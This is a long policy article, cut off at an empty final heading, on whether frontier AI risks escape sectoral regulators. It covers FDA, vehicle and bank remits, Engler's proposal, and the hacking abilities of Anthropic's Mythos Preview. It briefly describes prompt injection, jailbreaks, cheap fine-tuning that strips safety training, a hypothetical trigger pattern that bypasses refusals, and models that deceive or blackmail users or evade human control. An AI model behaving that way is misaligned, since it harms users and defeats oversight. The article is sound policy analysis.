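# The argument that frontier and general-purpose AI risks fit no sectoral regulator

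## What sectoral regulators do and what the argument claims

Most governments control dangerous products and services through sectoral regulators, which are public bodies whose legal powers cover one industry, product type or activity, such as medicines, banking or aviation. When a hospital or bank starts to use artificial intelligence, its existing regulator can apply the rules already in place. Some researchers, legislators and AI companies argue that this arrangement misses the gravest risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude that can be used for almost any task. They say these risks arise inside the company that builds the model, or spread across so many industries that no regulator has the power to deal with them. Legislatures must therefore choose between relying on existing agencies and giving some body authority over AI models or their makers.

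### Where a regulator's powers come from

A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gave it. Its statute lists what it may act on and what it may do, such as demand records, set standards, inspect premises or withdraw a licence. Its remit is the set of firms, products and activities on which it may lawfully act. An aviation authority that found a dangerous fault in hospital software could warn the health ministry, but it could not order the hospital to do anything.

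A statute must specify what it regulates, and legislators have chosen differently for different industries. For medicines, American law primarily regulates the product, so the requirements apply to each drug. For banks and insurers, it largely regulates the firm, and a big institution can have duties that a small one does not. In other cases it regulates an activity. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 commentary, lists activities that need a federal licence in the United States, including broadcasting on the public airwaves, running a nuclear reactor, drilling and commercial fishing.

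In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that drugs and banks are regulated differently because their risks change differently over time. What a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory does not normally make that drug riskier, and the process of developing drugs changes little from year to year, so checking one product at a time works. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so the supervisor has to keep watching the bank.

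Some regulators have narrow remits even though they cover many industries. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission acts against discrimination in factories, law firms and film studios, but only in employment.

### Existing agencies, a general AI law and a regulator for models

Existing agencies mostly reach AI through use-based regulation, meaning rules that apply when AI is used for a particular purpose. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, has warned employers that using AI to hire, monitor or promote workers can produce discrimination that federal law already forbids. In 2023 it joined the Federal Trade Commission (which protects consumers), the Department of Justice and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in pledging to apply their existing statutes to AI. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said there is "no AI exemption to the laws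 on the books."

A horizontal law instead sets one body of AI rules for all sectors. The best-known case is the European Union's AI Act, which Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, described as the first regime of its kind. They wrote while the Act was still under negotiation, and noted that general-purpose models fit awkwardly into European product law because it assumes that every product has an "intended purpose" and these models have no particular one. The Act that legislators adopted in 2024 contains separate duties for the providers of such models.

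A model-level regulator oversees general-purpose models or their developers, whatever the models are used for. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, created an office of this kind to regulate how large developers deploy their most advanced models, according to PJ Media's *Trump's National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The office sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. A legislature can evidently create a model-level remit without founding a free-standing agency, which affects how much the argument can prove.

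Any law of this kind needs a trigger, the legal test that decides whether it covers a model or company. Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on the company, and give the example of annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

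### From the developer to the deployer

A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is an AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. The definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The company that trains the model is the developer (upstream), and an organisation that uses it in a product or service is a deployer (downstream).

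GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, is a convenient example. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. With each attempt, the training program adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training did not have to be designed for particular uses, such as writing advertisements or summarising contracts. The trained model could do both to some degree, along with many other tasks, and other companies then found uses for it.

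They reached it through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send text to a model on the developer's servers and get text back. Küspert and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 applications built on GPT-3, serving over 100 different purposes. The developer keeps possession of the model, sets the terms of access, can log what customers do, and can cut off a customer who misuses the service. The customer chooses the use and may fine-tune the model (train it a little further on examples from the customer's own field), but often has limited means of testing or retraining the underlying model.

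Developers have two other common ways to release a model to the public. They can offer their own app, as OpenAI did in November 2022 with ChatGPT, which ran on a successor to GPT-3. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, as Stability AI and RunwayML did with Stable Diffusion, an image generator similar to one that OpenAI offered only through its own servers. Once the weights are public, a deployer with enough computing power can inspect and change the model, and the developer can no longer see or stop what people do with it. Developers don't always choose this route. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

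Suppose a software firm uses a model developer's API to build an assistant for assessing loan applications, and a bank buys it. The banking supervisor can examine how the bank lends and order it to stop using the assistant, but its power over the model's developer, two contracts away, is usually much weaker or absent. Sometimes fewer companies are involved. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, warn against treating developers and deployers as separate categories in law, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both. A model may also have no outside deployer. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model within its own company, whether or not it later releases the model publicly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses its model to make money on the financial markets.

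### The argument in five premises

Its proponents seldom set the argument out step by step. Put in order, it has five premises.

1. *A sectoral regulator can act only within its remit.* Hardly anyone disputes this, since it follows from what a statutory power is. A legislature can always widen a remit, however, so the premise describes the law of one country at one date.

2. *The developer is usually outside that remit, though only the developer can fix some faults.* Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive, for example, would enter a model during training, and that its users would generally have little ability to detect it or to deal with it competently. They might themselves be the victims, if a model defrauded or blackmailed the people it worked for. The word "usually" is there because governments do sometimes reach developers directly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced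 that it had received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came from the US Commerce Department, and Anthropic complied by shutting both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department ended the measure on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) records. This was an export control, a power over who may receive a technology. It is a blunt instrument for making a developer test or repair a model.

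3. *Some dangerous capabilities appear before anyone has chosen a use.* If a model can find exploitable flaws in software, it can do so when training ends, before any bank or hospital has signed a contract. The developer may not know. An unexpected capability, which many researchers call emergent, is an ability that a model turns out to have although its developer did not aim for it or predict it. In the interval before release, staff may already be using the model internally, and thieves may copy the weights.

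4. *Some severe risks cut across sectors or belong to none.* Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a model that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use at once. An attacker who learns how to plant instructions for it in ordinary web pages, a technique known as prompt injection, could make systems fail in many industries together, and each industry's regulator would see only its own part. A risk that belongs to no sector is loss of control: a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

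5. *Existing agencies, even when coordinated, cannot cover the remainder.* Coordination lets agencies share information and staff. It does not add to their legal powers. When the four American agencies joined forces in 2023, each still had only its own statutes to enforce, and whatever lay outside all four remits stayed outside.

*Therefore some body needs the model or its developer as its remit.*

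Premise 5 is harder to defend than premises 2, 3 and 4. Each of those three is a claim that some faults, capabilities or risks are of a certain kind, so one well-documented case would be enough to establish it. Premise 5 is a claim about every agency a country has, so defending it requires checking each agency's powers, and a single overlooked statute that applies to developers could disprove it. Whether it is true can also vary by country.

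Even with all five in place, the conclusion also requires that the uncovered risks be serious enough to be worth a regulator's attention. Two concepts help in judging this. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and information already pose. If a would-be poisoner could get from a model only what a library already holds, the uplift would be close to zero, and a gap in the law at that point would matter little.

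### The weak conclusion and the strong one

People who accept the argument often draw different conclusions from it. The weak conclusion is that some serious risks of general-purpose models fall under nobody's remit. The strong conclusion is that a new agency should fill this gap. The five premises directly support only the weak conclusion, because "some body" could be an existing agency with a wider remit, as in New York. Supporting the strong conclusion also requires comparing what a new agency would cost and achieve with the costs and results of widening a remit, passing a liability law, making audits compulsory, or leaving the matter to the companies.

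Anderljung and colleagues explicitly hold the weak conclusion. They expect sector-specific rules to be valuable but to leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. The British government, which relies on its sector regulators, acknowledged such a gap in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also hold the weak conclusion, want rules that cover the large developers but take no position on how strict those rules should be.

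Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued early and prominently for the strong conclusion in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Beier and MacCarthy also want frontier models to be licensed, but by "a designated government entity", which need not be new. The SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR bills now before Congress would each set up a new regulator within the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In the July version of the FRONTIER bill, summarised in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the regulator is an Under Secretary for AI Security who writes the rules and receives incident reports.

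The Trump administration rejects the strong conclusion. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on industry-led standards and existing regulators with subject expertise. It did not entirely reject the weak conclusion, since it also recommended that national security agencies acquire the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the concerns they raise. In September the administration and six large companies agreed on a plan of independent audits and internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation. In practice the administration has been less hands-off than that suggests. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR bill, which would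 require approval before any advanced model is released, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Other critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt even the weak conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI safety is not a property of models. If harm depends mainly on where and how people use a model, the regulators who already oversee those settings may be better placed to prevent it than the argument implies.

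## Why model developers fall outside most agencies' remits

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about law, so testing them means reading statutes. In the United States, the medical device regulator's authority depends on a product having a medical purpose, the car regulator's on it being a vehicle or vehicle part, and bank regulators' on a company having a banking charter. A company that sells a general-purpose model for no particular use usually meets none of these conditions, although its customers often do. There are exceptions, including a few large ones.

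### The intended-use test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A product is a device if, among other criteria, whoever is legally responsible for its label intends it for use in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), officials judge a company's "objective intent" from its statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. They can also take into account that the company knows customers use the product for a purpose it never advertised. But if the FDA has already authorised a device, the maker's knowledge that doctors use it in some new way does not by itself prove that the maker intends that use.

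Unlike a blood-glucose meter, a general-purpose model usually does not meet the FDA's test for a medical device, because its developer offers it for drafting emails, writing code and many other uses. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, the FDA wrote that foundation models are generally not intended for use as a device. If another company builds one into a product with a medical purpose, that product can be a device, and its manufacturer must show that it is safe and effective. The agency compared this with buying off-the-shelf software, where, in the words of older guidance, the manufacturer "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility".

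The FDA's position has changed little since. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce text, images or other content. The law firm Covington reports in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model. The paper also raises a new possibility, a voluntary "master file" in which a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a file could cover the origin of the training data, known failure modes and commitments about updates. Device makers could then refer to it in their own applications. A file would not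 clear the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for its product. The FDA says on its web page for the paper that the paper does not address whether these ideas fit within the agency's existing legal authority.

The FDA's manufacturing rules have a further limit. The legal definition of a device includes components, so a part made for a medical device can itself be a device. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope* exempts makers of components from the rules on quality management and only encourages them to consider the rules "as appropriate". The FDA could amend the regulation to remove this exemption, but that would still bring in only components with a medical purpose.

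A developer that sells a health product itself may fall within the FDA's remit. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using health records that users upload, with a disclaimer that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the disclaimer does not keep the product from being a medical device. They say that people will predictably use it to avoid paying for a doctor, and that if OpenAI leaves out features that would prevent this, the omission is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent. Their reading fits the text of the rule, but the FDA's leadership leaned the other way. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said in January 2026 that companies could offer software "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, as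 Becker's Hospital Review reported. Even if Martin and Peile are right, the FDA would gain power over only the health functions of one OpenAI product. It could not use that power to make OpenAI test whether the underlying model can break into computer networks.

### Vehicle parts and chartered banks

Under American car-safety law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can act on a motor vehicle or on "motor vehicle equipment", which the U.S. Code defines to include any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured. Suppose a carmaker builds a language model into a dashboard assistant that turns out to be dangerous. The law treats a defect in a part fitted before sale as a defect in the car, and it treats the carmaker as the maker of the part. If the government finds a safety defect, the recall provisions of the U.S. Code require it to order the carmaker, rather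 than the company that trained the model, to notify owners and remedy the fault.

In October 2000 Congress added original equipment to the recall provisions, but it repealed the amendment nine days later. The Secretary of Transportation can still change by regulation who counts as the maker of a part, so this remit could widen without a new statute.

The agency can also deal with a supplier directly. In 2015 it imposed a $70 million penalty on Takata, a Japanese company whose airbag inflators could explode, and coordinated the recall across about a dozen carmakers. The case resembles a flaw in a widely used AI model, since one company's faulty component had ended up in many other companies' products. But every inflator at issue was in a vehicle, so one agency could oversee the whole repair, whereas a model developer's customers are spread over many industries.

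Bank supervisors mainly have power over firms that hold a charter or licence. In June 2023 guidance, the federal banking agencies told banks that using an outside supplier does not reduce the bank's responsibility. But under the Bank Service Company Act, the agencies can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks, as if the bank were doing the work itself. The services named in the act are mostly clerical, such as bookkeeping and statistical work. It is unclear whether selling access to a general-purpose model would count, particularly when the buyer is a software firm that then supplies the bank.

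European legislators have gone further. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial authorities oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system, and their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain created a similar power in 2023. A financial regulator would directly examine any model developer on such a list, which is an exception to premise 2. But these laws are meant to keep banks and payments running, so they would give a supervisor good grounds to ask whether a model might fail or leak customers' data, and much weaker grounds to ask whether it could help someone make a weapon.

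### One flaw in a hospital, a bank and a school

An invented case shows how these limits work together. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow the instructions of whichever company deploys it. The training leaves a flaw that causes the model to do neither when a message contains a certain pattern of text. Three American software firms use the model through the developer's API. One sells hospitals a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, another sells banks an assistant for their customers, and the third sells schools a mathematics tutor. Once the pattern starts to circulate online, a patient types it into the hospital's intake form to jump the queue, a fraudster uses it to extract another bank customer's account details, and a pupil uses it to get the tutor to describe methods of self-harm.

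The FDA must first decide whether the hospital's triage tool is a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In an emergency there is little time for review. Under the FDA's earlier guidance, time-critical software did not qualify for the exclusion. The 2026 version drops most of that language but keeps it in at least one place, according to the National Law Review, so the tool's status is now less certain. If the tool is a device, the FDA can require the software firm to correct or recall it. The firm can filter out messages that contain the pattern, switch to another model or withdraw the product, but it cannot retrain a model that it reaches only through an API.

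As with the loan assistant, the banking supervisor can order the bank to stop using the product. It may also be able to examine the software firm, but the bank's charter gives the supervisor no power to issue orders to the developer.

Federal powers are weakest in schools. The US Department of Education does not approve teaching software. Its main leverage is federal school funding, and student-privacy law also lets it bar a school from sharing records with a supplier that has misused them. Neither power has much to do with what tutoring software tells a child. The school district can cancel its contract with the software firm, and the firm can write a filter.

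Even if everyone responds quickly and well, the result is three filters, each blocking the versions of the pattern that its author knew about. The flaw is still in the model, and therefore in every other product that uses it. The developer could block the pattern for all its API customers at once and then train the model further to remove the weakness. It would probably want to, since customers dislike buying a faulty product. But none of these three agencies can clearly require the repair, set a deadline for it or make the developer warn the other customers.

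Training that fixes the bank's problem could change how the triage tool ranks patients with chest pain. The FDA recognises in its August paper that a device may change because another company updates the model inside it, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Someone who understands emergency medicine would have to test the triage tool again, and the developer is unlikely to be the right company to do it.

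### Asking the developer once

For some kinds of fault, a rule addressed to the developer would be more efficient. Ritchie makes this case for Britain, where the government has conceded that existing regulators leave gaps, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie's example is a requirement that models resist jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Ritchie argues that a government can put this requirement to the frontier companies once, or to intermediaries thousands of times. The frontier companies, unlike the intermediaries, have the expertise and the means to meet it. Ritchie compares this with road safety, where some rules govern how people drive and others require manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

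GPT-3 alone had hundreds of applications within a few years of its release, and separate rules for each use carry their own compliance costs. Developers release new models every few months, and a regulator would need to check each of them, but that is still far less work than checking every product.

Efficiency does not prove a gap, because if every deployer could fix a fault at ten times the cost, the existing system would be wasteful but complete. Ritchie therefore makes a separate, stronger claim that only developers can mitigate some harms. The examples include a model that starts sexual conversations with children, one that helps an attacker hack a bank and one that evades human control. The example involving children is the least convincing, since a deployer can often filter what its product shows a child. Premise 2 depends on cases like that of the attacker, where a deployer can do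 little because the attacker will use the model through another product or directly from the developer.

Some deployers also want their suppliers to take more responsibility. In October 2026, American healthcare provider groups lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have an interest in this outcome, because they might otherwise have to pay when a device harms a patient. Their request leaves open whether the device maker or the model developer should be responsible when they are different companies.

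### Regulators that cover the whole economy

The strongest evidence against premise 2 comes from authorities that enforce consumer, data protection or competition law. Most of them can act against companies in almost any industry, so their powers don't depend on a model having a particular purpose. They have already used these powers against AI developers.

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily blocked Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, from processing Italian users' personal data. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes this as one of the first AI-related decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and says it was based on risks to vulnerable users, especially children. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a valid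 legal basis and failing to check users' ages properly. It had also acted against OpenAI in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month while the company added privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case in June 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of general-purpose models. It alleged that DeepSeek had violated a ban on unfair commercial practices by not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. The authority closed the case about six months later, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

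An American case shows that such a remedy can apply to a model itself. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it accused of deceiving users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The Commission relied on its power to stop deceptive practices, which long predates modern AI. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial-recognition models it had built with them. These models had a single purpose, but the legal basis did not depend on that.

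So developers of general-purpose models do answer to some regulators. In Europe, a data protection authority could probably pursue the leak in the bank example, and perhaps act on the tutor's handling of pupils' data. These authorities can also act quickly, as one did against OpenAI.

Data protection, consumer and competition law each cover only some of the harms a model could cause. Data protection law applies when a company processes personal data, but a model could learn dangerous chemistry from journal articles without any breach of privacy. Consumer law mostly protects people who buy or use a product. A customer who gets useful help with a cyberattack has no complaint, and the victims may never have bought or used the model. Competition law concerns mergers and market power. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent over a year looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and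 decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules.

The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices comes closest to covering model developers. It applies to acts that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A determined commission might argue that releasing a model with weak safeguards meets this definition. It would have more trouble with an unreleased model, because there may be no consumers yet.

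### Engler's proposal to hand over the model

If deployers carry the legal responsibility but lack the means to meet it, one remedy is to give them the model itself. Engler (2022) proposed this in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Under his proposal, a developer that wanted to sell a general-purpose model for hiring, medicine, education, financial services or another high-risk use would have to give its customer the model and documentation about the data and training process. The customer could then test the model as thoroughly as it liked, remove parts of it or retrain it. Engler objects to APIs because they restrict what a customer can change and because charging by volume discourages the extensive, routine testing that safety requires. Once the customer had the model, regulators could place all the duties on the company that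 uses it to make decisions.

This approach is attractive because existing regulators would need no new powers over developers. Engler is also right that a developer cannot guarantee a model's performance in every use. Even a well-designed model can grade essays unfairly, and nobody will discover this without studying how it grades them.

In the example of the three products, the proposal would help the triage firm most. With its own copy of the model, the firm could look for the flaw and try to remove it through further training, if it had the staff and the specialised computers. A large medical company might have these, but a small firm that sells mathematics tutors to schools almost certainly would not. Each firm would also be repairing only its own copy, so the flaw would remain in all the others.

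Engler acknowledges that his proposal does least for the severe risks that motivate the argument for a model-level regulator. He separates the risks of commercial use from "proliferation harms", such as fake pornography, harassment and disinformation, which arise because a model exists and is easy to obtain. He writes that his proposal does nothing to prevent these harms and probably makes them mildly worse. With a more capable model, the proposal would do more harm, because every customer's copy is another that could be stolen and the developer can no longer cut off someone who misuses it.

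He also claimed that no model-level intervention could prevent proliferation harms, which now looks too strong. Ritchie recounts that Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave selected organisations early access so they could prepare their defences. Restricting access may not work for ever, but it gave them some time. Under Engler's rule, Anthropic could not have offered Mythos commercially for a high-risk use in financial services without also handing over the model.

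A more modest version, in which the developer shares information but keeps the model, has fared better. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Under the FDA's proposed master files, developers would send similar information to the regulator, which suits those that do not want customers to see their trade secrets. Brown points out that deployers must also be able to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. If the triage firm reported the odd pattern of text on the day it appeared, the developer might fix the flaw before a fraudster tried it on the bank. Someone would still have to make the developer act on the report if it chose not to.

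### When deployers change the model

So far the flaw has come from the developer's training, but deployers can create flaws too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies and individuals who modify someone else's foundation model, by fine-tuning it or by adding software that lets it do more. Such changes can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening the original developer's safeguards. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and someone downstream could override that training.

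Weakening a model's safeguards does not always take bad intent or much money. In 2023 one group of researchers showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can accidentally weaken its refusals. Another group spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public. A rule that made only developers responsible would not cover what happened to a model after its release.

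Writing a rule for the people who modify models is also difficult. Williams and colleagues note that they are numerous, varied and spread across the world, and that they may know too little about the underlying model to recognise the danger. Under the EU's AI Act, a modified model can become a new model with a new responsible provider, but the EU's AI Office indicated that it expected this to apply to very few companies. That is because, under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a frontier model's safeguards could take a tiny fraction of that amount.

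Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should regulate upstream developers first and require them to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by limiting what customers can change through an API. They would add duties for downstream companies only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This works reasonably well while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, but a developer that publishes the weights has to take any precautions before release.

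Premise 2 therefore holds only for some faults. If a weakness arises in the original training of a model that customers reach only through an API, the repair falls to the developer, and an American regulator will usually struggle to order that repair except under economy-wide laws. If the triage firm had caused the flaw through its own fine-tuning, the FDA would be ordering the right company to fix it.

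## Dangerous capabilities that nobody planned

The flaw in the invented example caused harm through products that a hospital, a bank and a school had chosen to buy. Premise 3 concerns abilities that a model has before anyone chooses to buy a product built on it, and that can cause harm without involving any regulated product. This was largely a forecast in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. The premise's most serious test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model it held back because of its hacking abilities.

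### Three problems with frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues describe three problems that, in their view, set frontier models apart from most other software.

The *unexpected capabilities problem* underlies premise 3 and has several causes. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but its skill at a particular task can improve abruptly. Testers cannot try every task a general-purpose model might perform. A model's abilities also keep growing after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step, and a model can do more when connected to a calculator or a search engine.

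The *deployment safety problem* is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Users keep finding new jailbreaks. Harm also often depends on context the developer cannot see, since the same persuasive paragraph could serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Developers also have trouble guarding against abilities they don't know the model has.

The *proliferation problem* is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. Competitors commonly matched a newly announced result within one or two years. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model.

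The case against relying on sectoral rules combines all three. Suppose a new model can break into common software and its developer has not noticed. The developer offers the model to everyone through an app and an API, so the ability reaches people nobody could have listed in advance. Some of them work in hospitals and banks, which follow their regulators' rules on using AI. Others are criminals or hostile governments, which mostly ignore such rules and still have the model even if every hospital and bank complies. The developer can try to block the ability after discovering it, but some users will get around the block, and the developer cannot take back weights that are already public. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulating easily identifiable users in a few safety-critical sectors may fail to prevent severe harm, and that regulation has to begin while the model is still in development.

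This reasoning treats sectoral regulators as overseers of the people who use a model, but they also oversee many of the likely victims. A banking supervisor can make banks fix their software sooner even if it can do nothing about a criminal gang. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that using AI to find software flaws might help defenders more than attackers, if defenders can find and fix the flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Sectoral regulation could therefore reduce the harm from hacking even if it doesn't cover the model or its developer. How much it could do depends on how quickly the victims can prepare and how many of them have a supervisor.

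### What "emergent" means

Researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly as models get bigger, when the developer wasn't aiming for it, or when people discover it only after release. These often happen together, but they don't have to. For example, a model's chess could improve suddenly after its developer had worked on it for years, while its Farsi could improve gradually without anyone working on it.

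The best-known academic dispute is about sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected many examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, in which models did little better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests.

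Suppose the correct answer to a problem is ten digits long, and a model has the same independent chance, *p*, of getting each digit right. If the test counts only perfect answers, the model's expected score is *p*¹⁰. The table shows six successive models, each about ten percentage points better than the last on single digits.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Share of answers that are entirely right |
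|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left-hand column shows steady progress, while the right-hand column makes the first three models look incapable and the last look like a breakthrough. Much of the apparent suddenness disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic.

This is only partly reassuring for safety, because many dangerous tasks are all or nothing. An intruder facing ten defences, for example, must get past all of them to get in. The jump in the right-hand column would therefore be a real jump in harm. But anyone measuring the left-hand column would have had years of warning, so a sudden danger may still be predictable.

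Recent evidence suggests that forecasters can foresee that models will get better at hacking but misjudge how soon. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index. Most of the tests measure how well models write exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. Scores had followed a roughly linear trend since early 2025. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

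Measuring existing models has also become harder. According to Epoch AI, on several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, the models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly show a difference. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, not the much stronger version that partners received. In its system card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, Anthropic acknowledged that late in its evaluation it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It added that its judgements of capability increasingly rely on subjective impressions.

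Premise 3 does not depend on sudden jumps. If hacking ability rose by the same small amount every month, it would still be in the model before any customer signed a contract. The premise also does not require abilities that stay hidden until after release. Such abilities would weaken the case for a model-level regulator that tests models before release, because its tests would miss them too.

The argument depends on abilities that developers were not aiming for. If a company built a tool specifically to break into computers, legislators could regulate it by its purpose, as they do medical devices. Anderljung and colleagues leave such narrow tools out of their proposals for this reason, and note that the maker's intentions also make it easier to hold the maker liable. But if a model learns to break into computers because it has become a better programmer, a law based on intended use would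 not cover that ability.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. On 7 April the company announced that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

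Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. The company's security researchers were more explicit in a post quoted by Rathod (2026), writing that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack and that the ability was "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy."

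If that is right, the ability is the kind premise 3 requires. Outsiders cannot fully check the explanation, since only Anthropic knows how it trained the model, and no company wants to say it set out to build a weapon. But it is plausible, because a programmer who can spot and repair a subtle flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs to know. It would be surprising if training made a model much better at repairing flaws but not at exploiting them.

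The ability was less surprising than the headlines suggested. Anthropic had not aimed for it, but had good reason to expect something like it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already a notable jump when it came out in February 2026.

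### What outside testing found

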